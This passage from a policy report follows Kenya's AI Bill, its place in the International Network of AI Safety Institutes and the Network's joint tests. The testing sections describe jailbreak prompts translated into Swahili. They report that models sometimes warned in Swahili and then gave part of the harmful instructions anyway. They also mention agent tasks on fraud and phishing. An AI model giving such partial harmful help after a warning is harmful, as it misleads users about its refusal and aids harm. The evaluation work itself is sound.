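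In July 2026 the Bill still looked like part of the government's plans. Ngugi (2026), in *Kenya's AI Policy, As the Government Sees It*, wrote that the government was building AI policy through a dedicated Bill and tighter cybercrime law. By mid-October, the Senate's ICT committee had rejected the Bill. Ngugi (2026) reported in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* that the committee thought the fines, the threat of prison and the compliance duties together would drive local developers out of a young market. Ngugi found the concern reasonable, since most Kenyan AI companies are start-ups with thin margins, but pointed out that the gap in the law remains.

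The committee's reasoning resembles Ndung'u's warning in New York about compliance costs, though there is no sign that the senators had her in mind. The objection is stronger against some parts of the Bill than others. A Sh5 million fine could ruin a start-up and would hardly affect a large foreign company, but senators could have changed the penalties and kept the independent audits, which the Strategy also proposes.

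In the latest development, Whitehead (2026) reported on 4 December 2026, in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*, that the committee had recommended that the Senate not proceed with the Bill. The committee thought legislation should wait for a national policy, which is the order the ministry had set out in the Strategy. The Bill and the draft policy would have created two different sets of institutions. Waiting avoids this but adds further delay. More than twenty months after the launch, the policy was still unfinished, and a policy, unlike an Act, cannot by itself oblige a private company to submit its systems for testing.

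## Kenya in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes

Through the Network, Kenyan staff have helped other governments test AI systems. The first joint test with a recorded Kenyan role was published in February 2025, after Ndung'u had left office.

### How the Network began

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group of governments signed a statement of intent to cooperate on AI safety science. They wanted their AI safety institutes to do compatible work and reach a common understanding of the subject. The Seoul Statement set no specific goals, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The statement listed activities that cooperation "may include", such as coordinating research and developing tests together.

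Kenya was a late addition to the network. Italy and Germany had signed the Seoul Statement and were potential members, but in September 2024 Blinken and the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced that Kenya would take the last place instead. CSIS gives no reason for the choice. Ndung'u was in office by then, but it is unclear whether her ministry, Thigo's office or someone else in government arranged Kenya's entry.

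The founders met in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Besides Kenya they were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024), they set four priorities:

- **Research:** studying the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, and sharing the results.
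- **Testing:** working towards common methods, including through joint tests.
- **Guidance:** agreeing on how to interpret test results.
- **Inclusion:** sharing information and technical tools with countries "at all levels of development".

The wording is cautious. Members "plan" and "intend" to do these things, often only "where appropriate", and the text contains no budget or deadlines.

At the technical talks in San Francisco, the members discussed synthetic content (images, sound and text made by AI), how to test foundation models (the general-purpose systems on which companies build other products), and how to assess the risks of advanced AI. They agreed that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, open to many interested groups, regularly repeated and reproducible.

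### Thigo's reasons for joining, and Ndung'u's view

Thigo, who represented Kenya in San Francisco, said that safe use of AI "requires a strong international ecosystem", according to KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*. He expected the Network to help members share knowledge and avoid "fragmented governance that could hold back innovation". In the plenary session, he added that shared approaches to safety should make the benefits of innovation "accessible to all nations", as Mabonga reported in *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*.

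These reasons concern trade and development as much as danger. CSIS made a similar argument about fragmentation. If ten countries each measure safety differently, a company has to pass ten tests. That would be hardest on small firms, including Kenyan ones. Thigo does not name a particular risk from advanced AI in either news report.

Neither report mentions Ndung'u, and her speech in New York is only indirect evidence of what she thought of the Network. The Network promised the kind of help from abroad that she had asked for. But the initiatives she praised were UN ones, open to every member state, while the Network is a small group outside the UN. It also focuses only on the cutting-edge technology that she thought took up too much of the debate. She could easily have welcomed the help while doubting the agenda. Nothing in the speech shows that she sought or approved Kenya's membership.

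Thigo's office, the Office of the Special Envoy on Technology, later made a complaint much like hers. In January 2026 it co-hosted a forum in Nairobi with Microsoft, India's High Commission and others. Its newsletter, *TechPlomacy* (2026), reported a shared view that discussion of AI in the Global South should move "away from being predominantly risk-centric" and towards practical use.

### How Kenya could join without an institute

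The founders described themselves as "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices that facilitate AI safety and evaluation". Kenya had not yet named an institute, so it qualified under the second category. France and Australia had not yet named one either.

No known official document names the Kenyan office that fills the role, but it is most likely Thigo's. He represented Kenya at the launch, and according to Opoku's *What Kenya gets right on AI governance*, his office sits within the Office of the President and the State Department for Foreign Affairs. His office also runs an "Action Lab", which was planning an AI safety prize in early 2026 and has worked on the national AI policy with the ICT ministry. Stephanie Kasaon, one of four Kenyans credited in the Network's 2025 language test, gave "AI Action Lab" as her affiliation on another paper that year.

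The Network's test reports call the Kenyan participant "Kenya AISI", but this was probably the name of a small team rather than a separate institution. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) states that no African country hosts a dedicated AI safety institute or office. Kasaon, who had done Kenya's testing, co-wrote the paper. The ICT ministry also treated a national institute as something still to be built when it launched the Strategy in March 2025.

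The team may have become more settled since then. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) report that it has permanent staff and a multi-year mandate, but they found no public record of it having its own computing power.

### The joint tests

The Network has published three joint tests. The United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore led the first, which took place before the San Francisco meeting. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) calls this test a "proof-of-concept". The three countries tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, on three sets of questions. In the part that covered 14 languages, the model did much better in English than in Swahili or Yoruba. The report names only the three leaders, so it is unknown whether Kenya contributed.

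In the second exercise, published in February 2025, the members tested whether safeguards still work outside English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) gives the fullest account. The institutes translated about 700 English prompts into nine languages, including Swahili (Kiswahili in the reports), producing over 6,000 new prompts. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules). Singapore put the new prompts to two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and a third model judged whether each answer was relevant and avoided enabling harm. People at the participating institutes then checked these judgments in their own languages. Kenya did this for Swahili and wrote the analysis.

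On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The report does not reveal which model was which. The Swahili results were more worrying:

- On jailbreaking, only about half the answers were acceptable for at least one of the models.
- The two models differed by up to 31 percentage points within a single category of harm.
- Models sometimes gave a warning in Swahili and then supplied part of the harmful instructions anyway.

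A Kenyan clinic or bank that chose a model by its English scores could therefore choose badly. The figures are only indicative, because the testers ran the tests only once in each language for the main results and had few people to check the answers. Both models are also small and old by the standards of late 2026.

The third exercise, in July 2025, dealt with AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led on cybersecurity. Kenya had a bigger part than before, and its staff built ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, along with the tools for them. France was the only other member outside the leadership to add tasks. The Kenyans also translated the material into Swahili, checked the results and helped analyse records of the cybersecurity tests. Of the Network's tests so far, these fraud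 tasks come closest to what Orembo calls deployment risks.

The Swahili section of *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes three kinds of user in the scenarios: those who were openly malicious, those who meant well but gave ambiguous or risky instructions, and those who made ordinary requests that could do harm if the agent was careless.

Adan and colleagues report that the automated scoring disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on which model did the judging, and that the disagreement was generally worst in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. In the earlier language test, the judge and the humans had differed more than 5% of the time in six languages, and Swahili was not one of them. Automated scoring that looked adequate for single answers was much less reliable for agents. This is a good reason to have Swahili speakers in the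 Network, because without them nobody would have noticed the disagreement in Swahili.

Adan and colleagues found no fourth exercise by October 2026. Singapore and South Korea followed up on one finding by themselves, without Kenya. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports their tests of whether agents leak data during 12 routine office and web tasks.

### A new name and a new coordinator

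At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The United States had been the first chair. The ten members stayed the same, and Kenya was still among them when the Network met in Seoul in 2026. No later change is known as of December 2026.

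The network's name no longer includes the word "safety", and its members do not all have the same aims for it. The US government wants its participation to "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). Thigo's hope of benefits for all nations is a different aim, though compatible with this one.

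The Network's recent output is mostly guidance. In February 2026 it published areas of agreement on automated testing, and in Seoul it completed its first best-practice document, for outside organisations that test AI. The document covers how to choose a test, make results comparable and elicit a model's full capabilities. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) also lists papers by the Singaporean, Canadian and French institutes, but none by Kenya. The French paper is about what to test first when money, computing power and staff are short, a subject on which Kenya presumably had views.

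### What the seat is worth

Opoku regards membership as one of the main achievements of Kenya's technology diplomacy, because the Network is where governments work out how to test AI. Brookings, the US think tank, went further in April 2025 and wrote that Kenya "is shaping global standards". It cited only Mabonga's news report of the launch. At that point, Kenya's one recorded contribution to a joint test was its work on Swahili.

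The ten fraud tasks are better evidence of influence. The Network's work could also plausibly lead to binding rules, since CSIS expected that European regulators might draw on it when writing codes of practice for the largest AI companies, which also sell to Kenyans.

Adan and colleagues are more sceptical. They distinguish deciding what to test from controlling the computers and models that a test runs on. Between the second and third exercises, Kenya gained some power to decide what was tested but no control over the computers or models. Singapore ran Kenya's fraud tasks on its own platform and scored them by its own rules. Of the ten members, only Kenya and Canada have no record of running a model in any of the three exercises. Canada is a rich country, so poverty cannot be the whole explanation, and Adan and colleagues accept that either country may have chosen its role. The reports may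 also leave out some of what the smaller participants did.

Their criticism applies less to the language test than to the others, because anyone can download the two models it used, and Singapore published the prompts and scoring measures. Kenya could repeat the Swahili part without anyone's permission, provided it had the staff and computing power. But the makers of the most advanced models decide who gets access and on what terms, and a country with no institute of its own is in a weak position to ask for it.

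Computing power may become easier to get. Thigo's office and Cassava Technologies, an African technology company, have discussed installing 3,000 advanced Nvidia chips in Kenya for start-ups, universities and others to share. But Adan and colleagues found no documented Cassava programme that gives AI researchers access. Useful work doesn't always need that much computing power. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan group, studied speech recognition in two African languages with about 20 hours of processor time, and it controlled the design and running of the tests.

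### Proposals for an African institute

Segun and colleagues want more than a seat for one country. They found concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI in only 11 of the 41 African countries (26.8%) assessed by the Global Index on Responsible AI, which surveyed 138 countries.

The figure needs some care because the survey's data run from November 2021 to November 2023, before the Network, the African Union's strategy and Kenya's own strategy existed. The bar was also low, since a country needed evidence of only one of three things: government frameworks, government actions or work by non-state groups. Even so, the survey found no evidence of any of them in 30 countries. Kenya was the only country with evidence of all three. This evidence included the National Digital Masterplan, which Ndung'u had worked on and which called for assurance that AI systems operate safely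 before they are widely deployed.

The paper proposes an AI safety institute for Africa that would build on Kenya's experience in the Network. The institute would test African-made models, study risks in the region and seek enough computing power to examine the most advanced foreign systems. The paper also calls for tests in more than 25 African languages, an early-warning system for deepfakes and organised disinformation, and a yearly African Union forum on AI safety.

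Scott Timcke of Research ICT Africa, one of the co-authors, argued for such an institute again at a September 2025 webinar, which his organisation describes in *African perspectives are missing from AI safety*. Another speaker, Darlington Akogo of minoHealth AI, presented research in which he prompted an AI agent to design toxic substances. His work shows that African researchers can also produce evidence on the dangers that most concern the Network's richer members.

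A fairly small circle of people is making this case. Adan and Wiaterek also co-wrote the paper with Segun, and in January 2026 the centre that employs them both was discussing a part in the safety prize with Thigo's office. The two papers therefore do not independently confirm each other, but that doesn't make them wrong, and their account of Kenya's limited role rests on the Network's own reports.

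A continental institute would spread the cost, which few African governments could pay alone. But many governments would have to agree on where to put it and what to test, whereas Kenya could start on the national institute in its Strategy by itself. Either would need steady funding. Adan and colleagues found that all twelve African testing projects they studied, including Kenya's work in the Network, ran on time-limited resources. Most of the money for AI research in Kenya comes from foreign grants and multinational companies, according to the International Science Council (2026). An institute funded this way could end up testing its donors' products.
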